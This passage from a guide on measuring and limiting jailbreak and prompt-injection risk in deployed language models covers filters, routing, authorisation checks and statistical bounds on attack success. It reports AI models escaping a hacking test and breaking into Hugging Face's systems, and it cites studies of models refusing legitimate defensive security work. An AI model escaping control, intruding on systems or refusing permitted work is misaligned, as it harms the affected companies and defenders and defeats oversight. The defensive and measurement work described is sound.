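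But this arrangement doesn't fix B's own weakness, so the ASR on B stays at 8%. Every model also depends on the same filter, so an attacker who finds an attack the filter misses can use it against all of them. An outer layer generally can't read a closed model's activations, so it has less evidence than a filter built by the model's provider.

**Settings for each model.** The company could set a stricter filter threshold for B. Reducing the ASR on B to 1% would require raising the filter's recall from 80% to 97.5%. The filter would then miss 2.5% of attacks, and if 40% of those still succeed against B, the ASR is 0.025 × 0.40 = 1%.

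Higher recall brings more false positives. If the filter's scores for attacks and for harmless messages follow bell curves with the same spread, and 80% recall comes with a false-positive rate of 2%, then 97.5% recall would come with a rate of about 17%. While B serves a tenth of the traffic, the overall rate rises only to about 3.5%. During an outage that sends everyone to B, the filter would block about one harmless message in six, when customers are already having trouble.

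Separate settings also require more testing. Three models with two reasoning levels each make six configurations, and results from one may not hold for another. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* reports tests of 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort on a log-analysis task, and more effort sometimes lowered the score. The tests measured the quality of the analysis, not resistance to attack, but a company can't assume that safety settings carry over any better from one configuration to another.

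**Routing risky requests to the most resistant model.** The company could send every request about a dangerous subject to A and the rest to B. This would keep most of the savings from using B, and B's weakness matters less on requests where an attacker has little to gain.

The weakness of this design is the router. An attack that has got past the filter probably looks harmless, so the router may not recognise it as risky either. Suppose the router recognises half of the attacks the filter misses, and a tenth of the unrecognised requests go to B.

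| Design | Average ASR | ASR if the attacker can reach B at will | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common filter | 1.7% | 8% | B stays weak |
| Stricter threshold for B | 1% | 1% | About 17% false positives on B |
| Risky requests go to A | About 1.4% | 4.5% | A must be available |

An attacker who learns which requests the router misses would face the 8% rate again. An outage of A would also remove the protection if risky requests then went to B, so the application should decline those requests until A returns.

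The most resistant model is not always the right one to route a request to. A less capable model, like Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5, may be easier to fool, but its help can also be less useful to an attacker.

The stricter threshold does best in the table, but only because the example assumes the company knows that B's rate is 40%. A company that has not tested B has no basis for choosing a threshold, and would do better not to let B handle dangerous subjects. The designs also combine well, since a common layer can keep the log, enforce the limits on tools, apply a separate threshold to each model and reserve a short list of subjects for A.

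### Pinned versions and retesting

Settings tuned on one version of a model may not suit a later one. A company can pin the version it tuned on, so that its application keeps using that specific release, often identified by a date, when the provider brings out a newer one. Pinning gives the company time to test the new release before customers use it. But the application also misses any improvement in the model's resistance to attack, so each pin needs a review date. Providers also retire old releases. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, became unavailable before Nguyen and colleagues could measure how well it worked without attacks.

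A model's behaviour can vary under the same name. Leong (2026) tested whether forged instructions could make models delete files in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. The replies from GPT-4.1 carried identifiers for different backend deployments. Under the same system prompt and type of attack, the model tried to delete the files in 1 of 126 trials on one deployment and 16 of 74 on another. In other tests, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 100% in July 2026 to zero in August, but the wording and the test program had also changed, so that drop is weaker evidence of a change in the model.

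A company should repeat its tests on a schedule and after each announced update. It should also retest when it adds a filter, edits the system prompt, or changes the reasoning setting or the software that runs the agent. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in a simple agent program and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code or Codex CLI. Only 22% worked again. This doesn't show that Claude Code and Codex CLI are safer overall, because attacks that failed in the simple program weren't repeated and might work there.

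Each retest should use the same attacks and examples of the company's ordinary work on the old and new configurations. The ordinary work matters because testing only attacks would have made the reminder look like a clear success on Gemma 3 12B. It also helps to keep the old configuration ready to restore if the new one does worse.

### Controls that work when nobody notices the attack

Even a well-tested defence will miss some attacks. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, explains the approach of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping data strictly separate from commands. A language model processes both as one sequence of text, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that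 someone with fewer powers than the model can trick it into using its own.

David C therefore advises designers to rely more on ordinary code that limits what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. One simple rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, when the Turkish speaker's assistant opens a stranger's email containing a hidden payment instruction, it can no longer pay anyone, because the stranger couldn't make payments from her account. The rule would also stop the assistant from paying a real bill that arrived by email, but it could still prepare the payment for her to authorise in her banking app.

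**Authorisation outside the model.** Leong tested a program that checks each deletion against a permission the model never sees. In 750 of 1,350 trials, the program rejected a forged, altered, reused or unsigned record before it reached the model. In the other 600, the models made 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted area, but no file there disappeared. A simpler check that compared only file paths would have allowed 34 of those attempts.

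These results show that the code worked as designed, but they don't show how well it would resist an attacker looking for flaws in it. The check established where the agent could delete files, but not whether the user wanted them deleted. When a trusted component that already held a valid permission passed on the attacker's text, models deleted files within the permitted area in 31 of 42 trials.

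**Narrow permissions.** One short rule is enough for an assistant that can email only colleagues, but permissions are much harder to write for an agent that can run any command. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two published permission systems to their command-line agents and found no measurable reduction in attack success rate. One of the systems also cut the task completion rate by 64–75% on three of the four models where they measured it. The test may understate the protection, because their judge could count an agent as compromised for adopting the attacker's goal even if the permission system then blocked the command. Still, giving an agent a few specific tools is likely to work better than giving it a general one and trying to list every dangerous use.

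**Human approval.** A person can stop a payment that every filter missed if the approval screen shows the real recipient and amount. If the model writes the summary on that screen, an attack on the model can also change what the person reads. People who approve fifty harmless actions a day are likely to approve the next one without reading it, so it makes sense to ask only before actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

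**Spending and rate limits.** A $200 daily spending limit caps the loss from a successful theft, whatever text caused it. Limiting attempts also helps, because B's 8% attack success rate would grow to 34% over five independent attempts and 98% over fifty, though an attacker with many accounts can get around such limits.

A limit on computing costs is a poor substitute for a limit on actions, because a harmful command may need very little computation. In the INFUSE tests, a cost cap ended many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs early, and the judge found that only 3.2% of attacks had compromised the model. Automated checks for effects such as altered credentials or stolen files put the rate at 11.4%, though the two measures count different things.

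**Recovery.** Backups, payments that the bank can cancel and credentials that the company can revoke limit the damage from a successful attack, but only if someone finds out what happened. The NCSC post recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, and responding to failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed.

These controls do little when the reply itself is the harm. The assistant that told Maya to allow for twenty people used no tools and spent no money, and her family can't make her forget the answer. Nobody can take back a model's explanation of how to make a dangerous pathogen either. Account checks can restrict who gets to ask, and rate limits can slow someone who needs many answers. But dangerous knowledge, unlike a known password, has no exact string to block, so protection still depends on recognising the request or the reply.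 This is the best reason to keep a weak fallback model away from the most dangerous subjects.

### When safeguards block defenders

Stricter settings can also hinder the people who respond to attacks. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

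Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that several of its own models had carried out the attack together, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They had escaped from a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI was running with reduced refusals and without its production classifiers. The attacking models therefore had weaker safeguards than the models Hugging Face first turned to for help.

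Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* uses the case to argue that safeguards meant for the general public slow down security teams. It says that Hugging Face's "primary cloud LLM" refused and that switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face's statement confirms the refusals but refers to several models, names no provider and reports no delay. It adds that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

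*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and larger study, found the same problem in 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures count vague or evasive answers as refusals. All three models date from 2024, so the rates are not a guide to current models.

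Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or claimed authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. In the logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers, by contrast, models often accepted such claims without proof. Users' claims of authority are therefore a poor basis for a safeguard, since they can fail to help honest users while letting dishonest ones through.

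Cisco Talos suggests, among other options, a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to an unrestricted model under the organisation's control. This is reasonable for a small security team whose members the company has already checked. In a product open to the public, it would let any attacker reach the unrestricted model by getting the first model to refuse.

It is safer for the provider to verify the customer and relax only the relevant safeguards for that account. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, but only after the intrusion. A security team that expects to need such access should apply before an incident. Hugging Face also recommends having a capable model tested and ready to run on the organisation's own machines.

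## Measuring the risk that remains

Suppose testers send 500 attacks to a finished product with its safeguards in place, and none succeeds. The true attack success rate (ASR) could be zero, or it could be low enough that all 500 happened to fail.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

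(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05. After 500 failed attacks the bound is 0.6%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one attack succeeds, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 attacks.

The bound depends on what counts as an independent trial. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic made ten injection attempts in each of 110 environments, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on. If all 1,100 attempts are independent, the bound is 0.27%. But attempts in the same environment may tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, there are only 110 independent trials and the bound is 2.7%. Neither figure applies to an attacker who practises on Fable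 5.1 itself, because the testers developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### Too many combinations to test

An application might use five models, support eight languages and face four session patterns: a single message, a long session, several sessions on one account, and several accounts. That makes 5 × 8 × 4 = 160 combinations. Showing a rate below 0.1% for all of them, at 3,000 trials each, takes 480,000 trials. But each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so about eight of the 160 could be wrong. To be 95% sure that every bound holds, the testers would need about 8,100 trials per combination, or 1.3 million in total.

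Pooling the results takes fewer trials but can hide a weak combination. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one combination and never in the others. The average success rate over all 160 combinations is 0.06%, which meets the 0.1% target. If the testers spread 3,000 trials evenly, the weak combination gets about 19, and there is a 14% chance that all 19 attacks fail.

Published results often pool data in this way. Anthropic gives a single figure for harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time. If each language had the same number of requests, the failure rate could be 5.33% in every language, or 37% in one and zero in the others.

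A company with a limited budget can test in two stages. It first runs 30 trials per combination, 4,800 in all. If attacks on a particular combination succeed 10% of the time, 30 trials have a 96% chance of including at least one success. The testers can then concentrate on the combinations where an attack succeeded, those with the most traffic and those where a successful attack would do the most damage. The second stage needs fresh attacks, because a combination that looked bad in the first 30 trials may have done so partly by chance.

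If 160 combinations are still too many to test, 40 well-chosen ones can include every pairing of model with language, model with session pattern, and language with session pattern. Testing these would reveal a model's weakness in one language, but could miss a weakness that appears only when a particular model, language and session pattern are combined. Whichever design they use, testers should publish the worst result and its bound alongside the average.

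### Why the rate per attempt misleads

At an ASR of 0.5% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same 0.5% can also describe a much safer system. If safeguards fail on 10% of attempts in one scenario out of 20 and never fail in the other 19, the average failure rate per attempt is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts at each scenario would get past the safeguards in only 5% of scenarios.

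Anthropic's coding tests show how much this matters. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 prompt-injection attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and a stronger version of the attacker later repeated the test. The table covers models with reasoning on and injection filters off. The middle column is a calculation of how many scenarios would have had at least one successful attack if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

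| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios expected if independent | Attempts that succeeded, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 18 | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 | 40 | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 | 40 | 56.9% |

Successes clustered in the weaker scenarios, so attacks succeeded in fewer scenarios than the simple formula predicts. The results also depended heavily on the version of the attacker. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first version and much less safe against the second. Anthropic regards the second test as highly permissive because Gray Swan trained that attacker on the same 40 scenarios.

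The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect another model's answers. In the first test, a classifier sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the second, and none of those attacks succeeded. The rule of three gives upper bounds of 0.8% and 0.1% on the attack success rate, but these are best-case figures, because the requests came from only 40 scenarios and the classifier selected which ones reached Fable 5.1.

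Comparisons of attack methods have the same problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the established one had a single attempt. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests to an old Llama model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak.

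A more useful measure is the share of goals an attacker reaches within a stated budget of attempts, time or money. OpenAI now does this for multi-turn jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra, where the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. Testers have to run the full budget rather than extrapolate from a short test, because attackers can improve with practice, as they did when the leak rate rose over 277 rounds.

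Time to first success better reflects the effort involved, but it should be reported separately for each subject. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes one model that took testers about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. If testers never succeed, the hours they spent are only a lower limit on the time needed.

Neither measure reflects how severe a successful jailbreak is. Anthropic grades severity by how much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

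### Errors in the scoring

Most large tests use a language model to judge whether each attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its mistakes change the result:

measured ASR = recall × true ASR + false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

Equal judge accuracy on two systems is not enough to compare their attack success rates (ASR) fairly. In one example, both systems have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's replies correctly. Yet the measured ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge's recall (the share of successful attacks it identifies) is 76% and its false-positive rate (the share of failed attacks it counts as successful) is 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second.

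When successful attacks are rare, most of the replies a judge flags can be false positives. With a true ASR of 0.1%, a judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would produce a measured ASR of about 1.1%. In 3,000 trials, that is 33 or so flagged replies, which people can read to remove the false positives. The successes that the judge misses are much harder to find. If a judge misses 23.6% of successes, as FAR.AI's did, 3,000 trials with no recorded success support an upper bound on the ASR of 0.13%, compared with 0.1% for a judge that misses none.

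A judge that reads a language poorly can miss successful attacks and make that language look safe. Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time in each of two languages, and the judge catches 90% of the successes in one but 45% in the other. If it flags no failed attacks as successes, the measured success rates would be 3.6% and 1.8%.

The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a finding that LLM judges' verdicts were inconsistent across languages, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement with people was very low in some South Asian languages. These studies cover many kinds of judging, so the figures don't directly measure the error in a safety test.

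Choosing a better judge is also difficult. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared safety judges in four languages and found that the best judge in one language was not necessarily the best in another. A model's general knowledge in a language did not predict how well it judged safety in that language. Using a panel of judges may not help either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges disagreed substantially with each other, even though each was fairly consistent with itself. They agreed more on visible signs, such as whether a reply refused a violent request. Testers therefore need competent speakers of each language to label a sample of replies from every answering model.

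Some measurement errors come from test prompts that aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them when asked directly. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The high success rate reported for that category was therefore poor evidence of danger.

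Judges can also count fluent but useless answers as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work in which common judges counted invented answers as harmful, and another study whose judge initially flagged replies that contained no words. Marx and Dunaiski avoided some of these errors by labelling replies by hand as harmful, safe or unrelated. For single prompts, language clearly affected how the replies divided among the three groups, but it had no clear effect on the share that were harmful (p = 0.089). Counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack would therefore have exaggerated the danger.

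Experts disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker published what they said was useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. A test needs a written definition of success before it starts, because without one the attacker and the provider can both claim to have succeeded.

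### Test sets that models have outgrown

A fixed set of attacks becomes a less useful test once developers train on it or block its wording. VentureBeat reports that outside testers measured an attack success rate of 89% on GPT-5 at first and less than 1% within two weeks of patching. The drop shows that OpenAI fixed what the testers had found, but it doesn't show how the model would have handled new attacks. In October 2025, *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues) tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

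OpenAI tries to limit this problem by taking half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it did not use to produce training data. It has also retired two injection tests that recent models nearly always pass. Age can also distort results in the opposite direction. Gray Swan builds a benchmark from attacks collected in public competitions, and models attacked there tend to do worse on it because the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparisons.

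### Comparing published figures

Five results from 2025 and 2026 show that developers, independent testers and government institutes often measure different things. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises AISI's earlier work.

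| Tester and target | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity jailbreaks refused by the model | 91.5% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Injection success within 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| FAR.AI, GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreaks among preset attacks | None |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Whether experts could find a universal jailbreak | They found one |
| AISI, successive models | Time to find a universal jailbreak | From minutes to several hours |

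AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cybersecurity query that OpenAI had supplied, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Both results can be right, because AISI's experts could adapt to the model and FAR.AI used preset attacks. OpenAI may also have fixed the weakness between the two tests. Tests with preset attacks are easier to repeat and compare across models, but expert testing provides better evidence that a determined attacker could succeed.

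Figures from nearly the same benchmark are easier to compare. On Gray Swan's injection tests, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for Astra. For the Fable test, Anthropic turned off its injection filters but left on other classifiers, which passed 23% of the runs to an older model. The gap is probably real, since Astra had its safeguards on, but this is more a comparison of two products in particular configurations than of two models.

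Results from one developer's successive reports can't be reliably compared either. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and data change. Anthropic disclosed that some runs labelled "without thinking" in past cards had used reasoning because a default setting had changed.

A percentage may also be based on a very small sample. VentureBeat reports that attackers given 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen broke through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's current version of this test uses 14, so the apparent benefit of the safeguards probably comes from a difference of three scenarios.

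Developers also choose what to emphasise. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says Anthropic disclosed weaker resistance to injections and worse handling of self-harm, but under a reassuring headline. It found the same pattern in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Separate scores for each type of test make selective emphasis harder. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), which compares seven models, has separate leaderboards for standard benchmarks, adversarial attacks, multilingual tests and compliance.

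### Long conversations in several languages

Few tests combine the two conditions a multilingual service has to worry about. Marx and Dunaiski's test comes closest, but its human testers stopped after ten messages and the models it covered are old.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested much longer conversations, in which three open models each played both the assistant and a persistent user. Depending on the model and request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The safe share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the 51st.

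The decline is large, but it comes from only two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. Each model had 2,500 long conversations per request, which makes the estimates precise for those two requests but doesn't show how the models would respond to others. Conversations continued after the model's first unsafe answer, so the safe-reply rate isn't one minus the ASR. Llama Guard 4 was the only judge, and if it makes more mistakes late in a conversation, some of the decline could be a scoring error.

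*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical conversations in Japanese but stops at three turns, partly because about 74% of its conversations had finished or reached their goal by then. *MultiBreak* (2026), another multi-turn benchmark, criticises earlier ones as small extensions of single-message tests or synthetic sets with narrow coverage. None of these results show how a current model behaves on the fortieth turn of a conversation that switches between two languages, so a company that needs to know has to test it or list it as unknown.

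### A sample statement of residual risk

For example, a landlord might use an assistant that answers tenants' questions, looks up their records and books repairs. The main worry is that someone will trick it into revealing another tenant's details. The landlord tests two models in three languages with two session patterns, which makes 12 combinations. Each combination gets 300 different scenarios, and a scenario counts as a successful attack if any of 20 attempts works. The judge catches 90% of known leaks in each language, so the landlord divides the bounds on the attack success rate by 0.9.

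| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Text conversations in English, Spanish and Polish with main model A or fallback model B, both at fixed versions. The assistant can open one tenant record per session. |
| Attacker assumed | Someone with one account and 20 attempts, who adapts after each failure. |
| Bounds, 95% each | At most 1.1% of such attackers succeed in each of 11 combinations, where the test found no success. At most 4.3% succeed against model B in Polish over several sessions, where 6 of 300 scenarios failed. |
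| Expected harm | If 50 people a year attack and all use the weakest route, up to about two disclosures a year on average, each of one record. |
| Untested | Mixed-language messages, images, several accounts working together, sessions more than 30 days apart, and more than 20 attempts. |
| Accepted harm | The operations director accepts up to two single-record disclosures a year until 1 June 2027, but no disclosure of records in bulk. |
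| Events that trigger a new test | A new model version, language, tool or filter; a changed system prompt or reasoning setting; a confirmed disclosure; a published attack that works on either model; or the expiry date. |

Pooling the 12 combinations would have given 6 successes in 3,600 scenarios, or 0.17%, and hidden the weak route. The least certain number is the estimate of 50 attackers, which laboratory tests can't measure. If 500 people tried, the same bound would allow about 22 disclosures a year. The landlord could avoid relying on that guess by preventing model B from opening tenant records, but the assistant would then be less useful whenever model A is down.
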